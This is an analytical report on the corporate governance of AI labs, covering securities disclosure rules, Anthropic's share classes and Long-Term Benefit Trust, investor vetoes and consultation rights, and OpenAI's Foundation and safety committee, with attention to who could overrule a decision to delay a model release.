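Item 403, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a table of everyone who owns more than 5% of any class of the company's "voting securities". The rule suits companies whose owners get their influence by voting. At Anthropic it covers the trust and the founders' company, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the election of the trust's directors.

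Amazon and Google hold the nonvoting shares, known as Class N. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article on the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%. Amazon's stake exceeds the 12% ownership cap in its agreements, so the cap presumably counts shares differently. The June press estimate of a stake in the mid-to-high teens was therefore closer to 14.6% than the cap suggested.

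Because these stakes carry no votes, they also fall outside Item 404. That rule, eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, requires a company to describe any deal above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executives, their close relatives, and the large holders covered by Item 403. Item 404 therefore does not cover Anthropic's commitment to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, though it would cover a $150,000 consulting contract with a director's sister.

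Item 404 also requires a company to explain how it reviews and approves related-party deals. Because Amazon is not a related person, the rule doesn't require Anthropic to disclose whether its independent directors approve a contract with Amazon or whether executives can sign it alone.

Giving Amazon ordinary voting shares would fix only part of this. Item 404 exempts loans from large holders, so Amazon's convertible notes would still be exempt. A supplier can also fall outside the rule by owning less than 5%. Broadcom bought $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside the offering, which gave it less than 0.1% of the company, but Anthropic will owe it about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

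Anthropic discloses the two stakes and the minimum commitments in its prospectus, and says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". But the information is scattered through a document of more than 300 pages, and a reader has to know which companies to look for. Disclosure under Item 404 would have put each deal in one place, with the partner's name and the size of its interest.

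Schedule 13D has the same gap, although the investor files it, not the lab. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a registered class of voting stock and may try to influence the company must file one within five business days. Item 6 covers any agreement the investor has about the shares, including loans, options, profit-sharing and promises about how to vote. It could reveal a pact between two investors that the lab never signed, which Item 601 would not. But nonvoting shares don't count toward the 5%. Passive investors, and many who bought all their stock before a company listed, can file the shorter Schedule 13G, which has no section on agreements. Neither schedule requires disclosure of a supply contract unless it also concerns the shares.

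### Share classes and risk warnings

Two other items cover nonvoting investors, but in less detail. Item 202 requires a description of the shares on sale and of any other class that limits their rights. Readers can therefore learn that Class N shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes that Amazon never had. The item covers rights that belong to a class of shares, so it would not reveal a promise to consult Google before a release if that promise were in a cloud contract.

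Item 105 requires a company to explain the main factors that make its shares a risky investment. A company has to warn investors if its dependence on a supplier could hurt them, even when it doesn't have to file the supply contract. That makes Item 105 the broadest of these rules, but it is also the least precise, because a general warning that partners' interests may conflict with the lab's can satisfy it. A reader can't tell from such a warning whether a partner must give three months' or three years' notice to end a contract, or whether the partner can act at all when a model is late. The law on half-truths is the main protection against vague warnings.

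### New contracts after the listing

A registration statement describes a company on one date. Now that Anthropic is public, it must also announce some new contracts on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for important events between quarterly reports. The form's Item 1.01 uses roughly the same definition of a material contract as Item 601(b)(10). A new financing agreement that gave a lender a veto would probably qualify if the sum were large enough. A new cloud contract would usually be exempt as ordinary business.

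The timing rule also leaves a gap when an agreement becomes material only after a company has signed it. PwC's *Section 102. Item 1.01 Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement* reproduces an SEC staff answer saying that the company doesn't have to file an 8-K in this case and can wait until its next periodic report to file the agreement. A loan veto is likely to become material this way, as the lab's cash runs down. The public could learn of it up to a quarter late, and even then only if the lab's lawyers noticed that it had become material.

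### Reading both sides of eighteen ties

Many of Anthropic's partners also report to the SEC, so outsiders can sometimes find in a partner's filings what Anthropic left out of its own. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) tested how often this works. It compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with everything the partners had filed in 2026. It counted each relationship between Anthropic and another company as a separate tie, so Google's shareholding and its cloud contract counted as two. It then checked whether each company had named the other.

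| Who named the tie | Number of ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data center company Nscale |
| Anthropic only | 8 | NVIDIA |
| The partner only | 4 | Akamai, an internet infrastructure company |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave, a cloud company |

These ties are harder to follow than even the first row suggests. Broadcom named Anthropic in an 8-K in April but called it only "our customer" in its quarterly report. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus and then called it "Customer B". Of the four companies, only Amazon used Anthropic's name in its latest quarterly or annual report.

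Amazon reported the most about its position. At the end of September it valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, of which $146.2 billion was in convertible notes and the rest in nonvoting preferred stock. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Borrowers and lenders measure a debt differently, so some difference is normal, but outsiders could see the $15.7 billion gap only because both companies published a figure.

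Alphabet, Google's parent, did not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings. It reported a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company" and said that its investment gains came largely from one private company. Microsoft did not name Anthropic either, although Anthropic has promised to pay it at least $47.2 billion by June 2033.

These two companies are probably silent because they are so large. Alphabet leaves Google's cloud contract unnamed, and that contract is worth about $16.5 billion a year, or roughly 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Akamai's contract is worth only about $1.66 billion a year, but that is 39% of its revenue, and Akamai announced the deal in an 8-K as "no longer immaterial in amount or significance". Each partner judges materiality by its own accounts, so the partners with the most money to put into a lab have the least reason to identify it. Amazon is an exception, because it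 names Anthropic even though its contract is worth only about 1.5% of its revenue.

Other readings of the filings support the main figures. Sean's article, based on an earlier amendment, gives the same minimum commitments to Google and Amazon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites the $18 billion investment in Anthropic listed in Amazon's quarterly report, which is consistent with Amazon's place in the first row.

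The count depends on the search dates and on how relationships are split or merged. NVIDIA named Anthropic in a quarterly report in November 2025, so a search that went back two months further would have found five ties that both companies named. Cape Fear could calculate the contract's share of the partner's revenue in only seven cases, and none fell between 4.1% and 39%, so the comparison can't show how large that share must be before companies name a customer. It also can't show that anyone broke a rule, because the companies' judgments about what they had to disclose are private. The most serious limit for safety is that the comparison only records whether companies name a tie. Both companies can name one and still leave out a veto, and a partner that Anthropic never mentions may have no control rights.

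### What private labs reveal

A private lab must disclose far less to the public. When it sells shares under Regulation D, a common exemption from registration, it must file Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the company's directors and executives, the exemption it relies on, the amount it has raised and the number of investors. It does not name the investors or describe their rights, and the company can decline to state its revenue. Some private companies use a different exemption and don't file the form. If a cloud company bought a fifth of a lab and a veto over its new loans, Form D would show one more investor and a larger amount raised.

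Listed partners sometimes reveal more. While Anthropic was private, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic paid it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Because SpaceX was selling shares, safety researchers could learn that the owner of a rival lab could withdraw some of Anthropic's computing capacity within three months.

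OpenAI has no public registration statement, but Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), an agreement Amazon attached to an 8-K in February, shows some of the conditions on OpenAI's funding. Amazon promised to buy another $35 billion of OpenAI's stock, but the promise lapses if a separate collaboration agreement between OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business ends first. Ending that collaboration could therefore cost OpenAI any of the $35 billion it had not yet received.

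Another condition depends on a "Specified Event", a term whose definition Amazon has blacked out. OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days after its senior managers learn of one. It might be a regulatory problem, a missed launch or something unrelated to models, and an outsider can't tell whether a safety delay would count. Amazon also blacked out two conditions concerning commercial agreements, as well as the definition of "Mandatory Funding Event", an event that can oblige Amazon to pay early.

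Amazon marked these passages as "not material", and it may have been right, because the test was whether they mattered to Amazon's own investors. A condition that decides whether a lab gets its next $35 billion might barely affect the value of Amazon's shares. If OpenAI goes public while the agreement is in force, it will probably have to file its own copy. It could black out the same definitions only if it judged them immaterial to people buying OpenAI shares.

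## Votes, board seats and trusts: who chooses the people who decide

Choosing a lab's directors is an indirect way to overturn a safety decision. An investor who tries it has to act through several people, any of whom may refuse.

### From a vote to a release

Suppose a lab has seven directors and one investor can elect four of them. The chief executive delays a model for six months over safety, and the investor wants it released now. The investor can't order the directors to release it, because under Delaware law directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever elected them. But the investor can choose candidates who already favor fast releases. Four such directors can outvote the other three, tell the chief executive to release the model, and dismiss a chief executive who refuses.

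The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to elect them. An investor who can only elect directors must wait for the next annual meeting, and by then the six months may be over, but one who can also remove them at any time may be able to change the board within days. Directors who know this may give in to the investor without being removed.

Legal power over a board can still fail in practice. In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to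 Fortune (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made the threat credible by offering them jobs.

The reasons for the dismissal are still disputed, so the episode is weak evidence about how a board would fare in a conflict over a dangerous model. It is better evidence that a board needs the staff's support, whatever its legal powers.

Directors whom nobody can remove can also harm the company. After Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the brand kept an independent board, which later tried to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven American states then sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the independent directors could do as they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". A lab that gives outsiders power over its board therefore has a legitimate reason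 to let someone overrule them, but deciding who should have that power is difficult.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of shares. The table draws on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
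|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| A | The public, the founders and others | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
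| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class T share belongs to a trust with five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so an investor can't vote a friendly trustee into office. But a trustee can hope for a job at the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the empty seat opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

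The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions but can't forbid a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they chose or replace them with directors who agreed.

A trust with the right to elect a majority of a board can still have fewer directors than that on it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) used the charter then in force to work out who had elected each director. The trust had four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was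 a director and had no conflict of interest. In early October, therefore, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the two other directors chosen by shareholders could have outvoted the trust's directors on a release, even though the trust's rights had not changed.

The Class F share gives the founders control of general votes, however little stock they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. At that ratio, the seven founders together would own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. The Class F share would still carry 50.1% of general votes if they gave away more or if Anthropic issued new shares.

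The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock over a director whom 60% of the Class A votes support, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the director wins. Class A holders, who can't otherwise win a vote against the founders, therefore decide the outcome in a deadlock, while Amazon and Google still have no say.

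Fund managers have long objected to giving founders extra votes, but the practice is common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. The trust is the more unusual part of Anthropic's structure, because founders elsewhere normally elect the whole board.

### Who could overturn a delay at Anthropic

Suppose the trust has filled all four of its board seats, and those directors vote to hold back a model that the founders want to release. The founders' 50.1% lets them elect the other three directors, but not remove the trust's four. Public shareholders can't remove them either. Amazon has no votes, though it could complain or refuse to invest again.

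Mowshowitz found that the founders could still overrule the trust if the employees joined them. They would not need the trustees' consent or any votes from Amazon, Google or the public. Readers can check the exact majorities in the trust agreement that Anthropic filed.

Class E probably exists partly for this purpose. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a planned class of employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Employees might be a check on the founders, since many of them joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But they also own ordinary shares or options, which could lose value if a model is late, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023.

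Rijo also found in the exhibits that employees who join a competitor lose their special voting stock. Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep rivals' staff from voting on its affairs, but the rule means that researchers who resign in protest over a release and move to another lab lose their say in whether the founders may overrule the trust.

In the reverse case, the founders want to delay a model and shareholders want the revenue. The structure protects the delay well because Class A holders can't elect a different board and a bidder can't buy control on the stock exchange. The founders would still need the trust's directors to agree, since those directors could dismiss Amodei. No share class can guarantee that the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, and Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether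 it would.

The balance changes as the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the Class T share has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, and thinks it looks more suited to good governance than to AI safety. The concern is fair, because none of the four trustees is known mainly for technical work on AI safety, though they can seek advice and choose directors who know more than they do.

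KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, says that the board at that stage divides into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so that only one group faces election each year. On a board of seven, even a hostile shareholder who got past the trust would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority. This delay gives a cautious board more time to hold back a model, but it also protects a reckless one.

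Until then, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A board committee normally has only the powers that the board gives it, so outsiders can't tell from this committee's name whether it can stop a release.

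### What critics guessed before the filing

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that shareholders could overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees, and the size of that supermajority would grow over time. The article presented this last route as a "failsafe" for investors but did not give the percentage of shareholder votes required.

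In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed labs' safety practices, argued that nobody could judge Anthropic's trust without knowing how large a shareholder supermajority was needed to override it. If a few investors held much of the stock, a supermajority might be easy to assemble, and the site named Amazon and Google as possible members. Even if never used, the power to override might deter the trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked. The site said publishing the percentages was unlikely to hurt Anthropic unless they made the trust look weak.

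Some of this information was public before the listing, because anyone can order a Delaware company's charter from the state. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists a threshold of 75% of voting power that applied until November 2025. An automated check on the page says that this was one of two routes, that the other required majorities of founders and preferred shareholders, and that the 75% excluded nonvoting preferred stock. Automated checks make mistakes, but if this one is right, Amazon's nonvoting preferred stock did not count toward the threshold. In 2025, the New York Times reported on court documents showing that Google had no votes, board seat or observer at Anthropic.

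By October 2026, loops could find no provision in the charter letting shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The post also mentioned a private Voting Agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors. On October 22, four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

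| Outsiders' guess | After the filing |
|---|---|
| Someone can overrule the trustees without their consent (AI Lab Watch) | Right. The founders and employees can do it together |
| Amazon and Google might be able to do it (AI Lab Watch) | Wrong as far as their Class N shares go, since these generally carry no votes |
| Anthropic would amend its charter again to give the founders special votes (loops) | Right. The Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote |
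| Anthropic might publish the trust agreement as part of the listing (loops) | Right |
| A Voting Agreement might bind the trust's choice of directors (loops) | Still open. Rijo's inventory lists a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement |

The filing shows that founders and staff hold the power, not the profit-seeking outside investors whom critics worried about. The critics were right that the trust did not have the last word. Control by insiders is better for safety if they care about it more than Amazon does, but they also have a financial interest. At the offer price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and a founder who gives away 80% still keeps about $4 billion.

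Private companies commonly end their voting agreements when they go public, so the one that worried loops may no longer exist. An older clause could still matter. AI Lab Watch quoted a passage from the 2023 article saying that groups of shareholders could enforce the trust if they had held enough of the company's "equity" for long enough. Nonvoting stock is normally equity, so Amazon might be able to sue the trustees over their duties even though it can't vote against them, depending on how the filed agreement defines "equity".

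Without the exact threshold, readers can't tell how much support founders would need from other voters to reach "a supermajority" and overrule a trust. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that overruling the trust takes 75% of all general votes and the founders have 50.1% through a special share. They need another 24.9 points, which is half of everyone else's votes. At an 85% threshold, they would need 70% of everyone else's votes. If the special share didn't count, founders who owned a tenth of the stock would need nearly three-quarters of the other votes at the 75% threshold. All three arrangements fit Anthropic's 2023 public description.

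### Amazon's 12% cap and 14.7% stake

A November amendment to the filing projected a 14.7% stake for Amazon, which appears to exceed its 12% cap, but the two percentages may count different shares. According to EconoTimes, the 14.7% is Amazon's share of all Anthropic's capital stock, voting and nonvoting, after the offering and the accompanying private sale. The contract that sets the 12% cap may also count shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' options, which would make Amazon's percentage smaller. Those shares would have to add about 22% to the total to bring 14.7% down to 12%.

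The cap might instead restrict only the shares Amazon receives under one financing agreement. Google's agreement for its November purchase works similarly. It let Google buy about $10 billion of Class N shares, or fewer if the full purchase would take Google over an ownership threshold, with Anthropic receiving the rest of the money through a note. According to 2025 court documents, Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic, above its 13.4% stake after the offering.

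On any of these readings, Amazon's percentage is not a share of the votes. Raising the cap from 12% to 20% would give Amazon more of the profits and a stronger financial interest in model releases, but it would not let Amazon choose a director.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, but its stake didn't come with a board seat. Only the Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them.

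OpenAI is private, so no securities rule made it publish these terms. They became public largely because OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, that the nonprofit was not giving up too much. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed OpenAI's commitments in a statement saying she did not object to the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

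The undertakings go further on safety than Anthropic's share classes do. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, while Anthropic's directors must balance their company's mission with those interests. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to a model or halt its release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the corporation's directors can't abolish it. Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the board to change a model or halt its release.

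The committee's independence is less impressive. When the reorganization closed, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the corporation, so directors who approved the corporation's business plans also supervised its safety on behalf of the Foundation. An exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's board. He attends the corporation's board as an observer but doesn't represent an investor. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the corporation's board. If there are only two, they can raise concerns, but the other directors can outvote them.

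The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so, as at Anthropic, no outsider elects the people at the top. OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general, who may object, before it makes significant changes to its governance. That notice does not go to the public, so safety researchers might not learn of a change to the committee's powers until after it happened.

### Founder control at SpaceX

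Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive of xAI's owner, SpaceX, has long held most of SpaceX's votes, so no outside investor can elect or remove directors against his wishes. This prevents investors from using the board to make xAI release a model before he wants to, but it also means that nobody else can use the board to make him delay one. Anthropic's founders have less power, because a majority of them must agree on how to vote their special share and the trust chooses most of the directors.

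### Which terms should be public

Most rules about electing and removing a majority of the board easily pass the public-safety test. A lab should publish who fills each seat, who can remove a director and how fast, who fills a vacancy, and who breaks a tie. The smaller rules belong on that list too. With a seat empty on Anthropic's board in October 2026, an outsider who knew only that the trust elected a majority would have misjudged who could win a vote.

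Labs should publish the full terms of any power to overrule a trust, a foundation or a safety committee. That includes the exact percentages required, which shares count toward them, whose consent is necessary and how much notice the holders must give. Labs should also publish any promises about how a trustee or shareholder will vote, and any right to sue the trustees. None of these terms contains a price or a technical secret, so a lab would struggle to justify redacting them.

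Disclosing exact thresholds would show a hostile investor how many votes to collect, which is the one reasonable argument for secrecy. But a lab can counter that threat by raising the threshold or limiting whose shares count. Secrecy protects the trust only until the investor learns the number, perhaps from another shareholder, and in the meantime the public can't tell whether the trust has any protection.

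Rules that end or transfer control should be public too. At Anthropic, these include the deadlock rule for the Class F share and the 90-day rule that ends it. At SpaceX, they would include the rules for Musk's extra votes if he sells his shares or dies. A lab should also publish how trustees and safety committee members get and lose their seats, who pays them, and any moves they make from those seats to jobs at the lab.

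Amazon's 12% cap would probably fail the test, because it limits a holding that gives Amazon no say over the board. The rule that Class N shares gain votes when Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer would pass if the sale could change who controls the board. The sale can't do that while the founders agree and hold 50.1%. If they deadlocked, or once the Class F share had gone, the buyers of a 14.6% stake could decide a close election for the seats the trust doesn't fill.

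## Vetoes and consultation rights: who must agree or be asked

Amazon and Google can't vote for Anthropic's directors, but an investor that has negotiated a veto can stop a board from acting even without a vote. An investor that can't get a veto may settle for a right to be consulted.

### How a veto works

Suppose a lab's charter bars it from borrowing more than $5 billion without the approval of most of its preferred shareholders. Borrowing is the listed action, the preferred shareholders hold the right, and exceeding $5 billion triggers it, so the lab could borrow $4.9 billion without their approval.

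If the lab borrows anyway and the limit is in its charter, a Delaware court can declare the board's decision void. If the limit is in a contract instead, the loan normally stands, and the investor must sue for damages or try to get a court order before the deal closes.

A contract can also leave a decision with the lab but set a financial penalty for a breach. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom normally carry 9% interest, but Rijo reports that the rate is 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the extra four points would cost about $400 million in the first year.

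Shareholders can generally refuse consent for selfish reasons. A director whose approval the company needs has less freedom, because directors owe duties to the whole company. An investor that sells a rival model would therefore rather hold a veto itself than rely on a director's.

Most vetoes cover actions, so a lab rarely needs an investor's consent to hold back a finished model, though it may need consent for a loan to pay for the delay. A veto also can't force a release. Withdrawing a model that is already on sale is more likely to need consent, because it is an action and the veto could cover it.

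### Ordinary clauses that could block a safety decision

Lawyers call the usual lists of vetoes "protective provisions". Venture capital investors want these vetoes because they often own a minority of a company's shares. Many start-ups adapt model documents from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US industry group. The NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation* is a model charter, and its *Model IRA* (2025) is an investors' rights agreement, a contract between a company and its investors.

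The table lists actions that commonly need investors' consent. Safety is not the purpose of any of these vetoes.

| Action that needs consent | Why investors want a veto | Safety decision it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Spending more than the annual budget | Founders might waste the money | Doubling safety testing halfway through the year |
| Borrowing above a set amount | Lenders are repaid before shareholders | Taking a loan to pay rent during a long delay |
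| Creating a new class of shares | The new shares could outrank theirs | Issuing a special share that lets a safety trust elect directors |
| Selling or licensing important technology | The technology may be most of the company's value | Giving an outside testing body a copy of a model |
| Changing or leaving a line of business | They invested in a particular plan | Withdrawing a whole type of product |
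| Hiring or dismissing senior executives | They invested because of the managers | Replacing a chief executive who insists on a release |

Small differences in wording decide whether a clause applies. For example, a lab that expected to lose $8 billion this year might lose $14 billion because a model is late. If its spending hasn't changed, a veto over excess spending wouldn't apply, but a veto over borrowing would if the lab needed a loan to cover the extra $6 billion. Vetoes over licensing often exempt licences granted in the ordinary course of business, and lawyers could disagree about whether this exemption covers giving safety testers a free copy of a model.

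An investor could also use a veto over licensing to stop a lab from giving its best model to a buyer with poor security.

An investor can lose its say in a veto by not investing enough in later funding rounds. NVCA's model charter includes a sample "pay-to-play" clause that converts some or all of such an investor's preferred shares into common stock. If the veto belongs to the preferred shareholders, the investor loses its say along with those shares. The clause therefore weakens investors who refuse to fund a delay but also want to stop others from funding it.

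The model charter also discusses "blank check" preferred stock, which lets the board create a new series of shares without asking shareholders to amend the charter. A lab whose board had that power could raise money quickly during a delay, unless an investor could separately veto new shares.

### Anthropic's 61% rule

At some point between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a veto to its charter. Certain matters required approval from either 61% of the directors or the Electing Preferred Director, whom holders of voting preferred stock elected. The list of those matters was in an investors' rights agreement that Anthropic had not published. loops infers that Yasmin Razavi was the Electing Preferred Director in October 2026.

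The 61% threshold left the trust just short of being able to act alone. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier charter provided for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect three of five directors, or 60%, by that November. On the listed matters, the trust's directors would therefore have needed a vote from one of the two directors chosen by shareholders. The same would have been true on the seven-seat board of October 2026 with every seat filled, because the trust's four directors would have made up only 57%.

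The rule gave investors less power than an ordinary veto would. On a board of five, the other four directors could overrule the preferred director, and on a board of seven, any five of the other six could. The rule mainly stopped the trust's directors from deciding a listed matter by themselves.

How much this mattered for safety depended on the unpublished list. If the list included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's directors would have needed a shareholders' director to agree before they could replace one who insisted on a dangerous release. If it covered only loans and stock plans, they could have acted alone. Someone who read only the charter could not tell which was true.

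By September 2026, Anthropic had removed the 61% rule from its charter. The preferred director still had a weaker power over some new stock, including stock for employee option plans. Issuing that stock without the director's approval could trigger anti-dilution terms, which compensate existing investors when new shares shrink their holdings. loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably gave the director other powers too.

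The stock market listing appears to have ended the preferred director's role. Anthropic states on the cover of its registration statement that a general vote elects every director the trust does not choose, which leaves no seat for preferred shareholders. The 61% rule applied only while preferred shareholders had one, so it would have lapsed even if it had stayed in the charter.

Anthropic filed the investors' rights agreement with its October registration statement, but if the parties had already deleted the old list, the filed version may not show what the list covered. The charter only referred to the agreement, so the charter's text doesn't establish whether any of the matters concerned safety.

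### Vetoes in private contracts

A veto found only in a private contract is easier to hide than one in the charter, because anyone can order a copy of the charter from the state. A lawsuit over the investment bank Moelis & Company tested whether a Delaware company can give away much of its board's power by contract.

When the bank went public in 2014, an agreement required its board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for a long list of actions. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* notes that the bank disclosed it in its prospectus and later filings. A pension fund that had owned shares since 2014 sued in March 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), the fund argued that the agreement interfered with the board's management of the company, which Section 141(a) of Delaware's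 corporation law protects. In February 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed and ruled the agreement invalid.

Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature changed the law that summer. The new Section 122(18) lets a company promise current or future shareholders that it will get their consent before taking specified actions. Such a contract can't include anything that would be unlawful in the charter, and directors still owe their usual duties when they approve it. Seidel, Kernisky and Molinoff (2026) write in *Staring into the Void(able)* that the legislation had already softened the effects of the 2024 ruling by the time the appeal ended.

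The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on January 20, 2026, because the pension fund had sued too late, nearly ten years after the bank signed the agreement. The court treated the vetoes as at most voidable rather than void from the start, meaning that they stand unless someone challenges them in time.

Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether the vetoes were valid. The court also avoided ruling on the substance of the 2024 amendment. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* therefore overstates the ruling when it describes the court as "upholding" the vetoes. For new agreements, Section 122(18) now provides the legal basis that Moelis's vetoes lacked.

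A lab incorporated in Delaware can probably give an investor a contractual veto over withdrawing its main model without mentioning the veto in its charter. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so Delaware's corporate statute appears to let them hold such a veto even though their shares carry no votes. Shareholders could sue the directors for agreeing to the veto, but at a private lab they might never learn about it.

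The *Moelis* decision gives companies one reason to publish vetoes early. A shareholder who can read about a veto in a prospectus has little excuse for waiting ten years to challenge it, so early disclosure makes the company safer from late lawsuits.

### What the FTC found about consultation

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC could demand written answers under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so its staff could study contracts and internal documents that outsiders had never seen.

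A year later, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. At least one let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff found that partners had used these rights to different extents, and that the rights varied in how much they could affect a lab's daily work.

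The published version leaves out the details that matter most for safety. One sentence describes a cloud company's right to give input on a subject, but the FTC blacked out the subject, which might be a budget or the release of a model. Readers also can't tell which company held a right when the text refers only to "at least one partnership." The FTC withheld or anonymized such details to protect the companies' trade secrets and confidential information.

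The report gives the staff's views, not the Commission's, and does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented. The documents date from September 2024 or earlier. Publicly reported investments in Anthropic were $2.55 billion from Google at that time and $8 billion from Amazon by that November. Both companies have since signed much larger deals with Anthropic, so the consultation terms may have changed.

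Even a right to advance notice can delay an urgent safety decision. Suppose a lab must give a partner ten business days' notice before any important decision, and its testers discover that a model on sale gives users accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus. If the notice clause has no exception for emergencies, the lab must either break the contract or leave the model on sale for two weeks.

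If Google had a right to early notice of Anthropic's delays, it could also plan a Gemini launch before Claude's customers knew the next model was late. But a cloud company that sells Claude has good reason to want early warning of a dangerous fault, because its own customers are using the model.

A lab can also give notice rights to a safety body. Anthropic's September 2026 charter required it to notify its trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops suggests this notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors.

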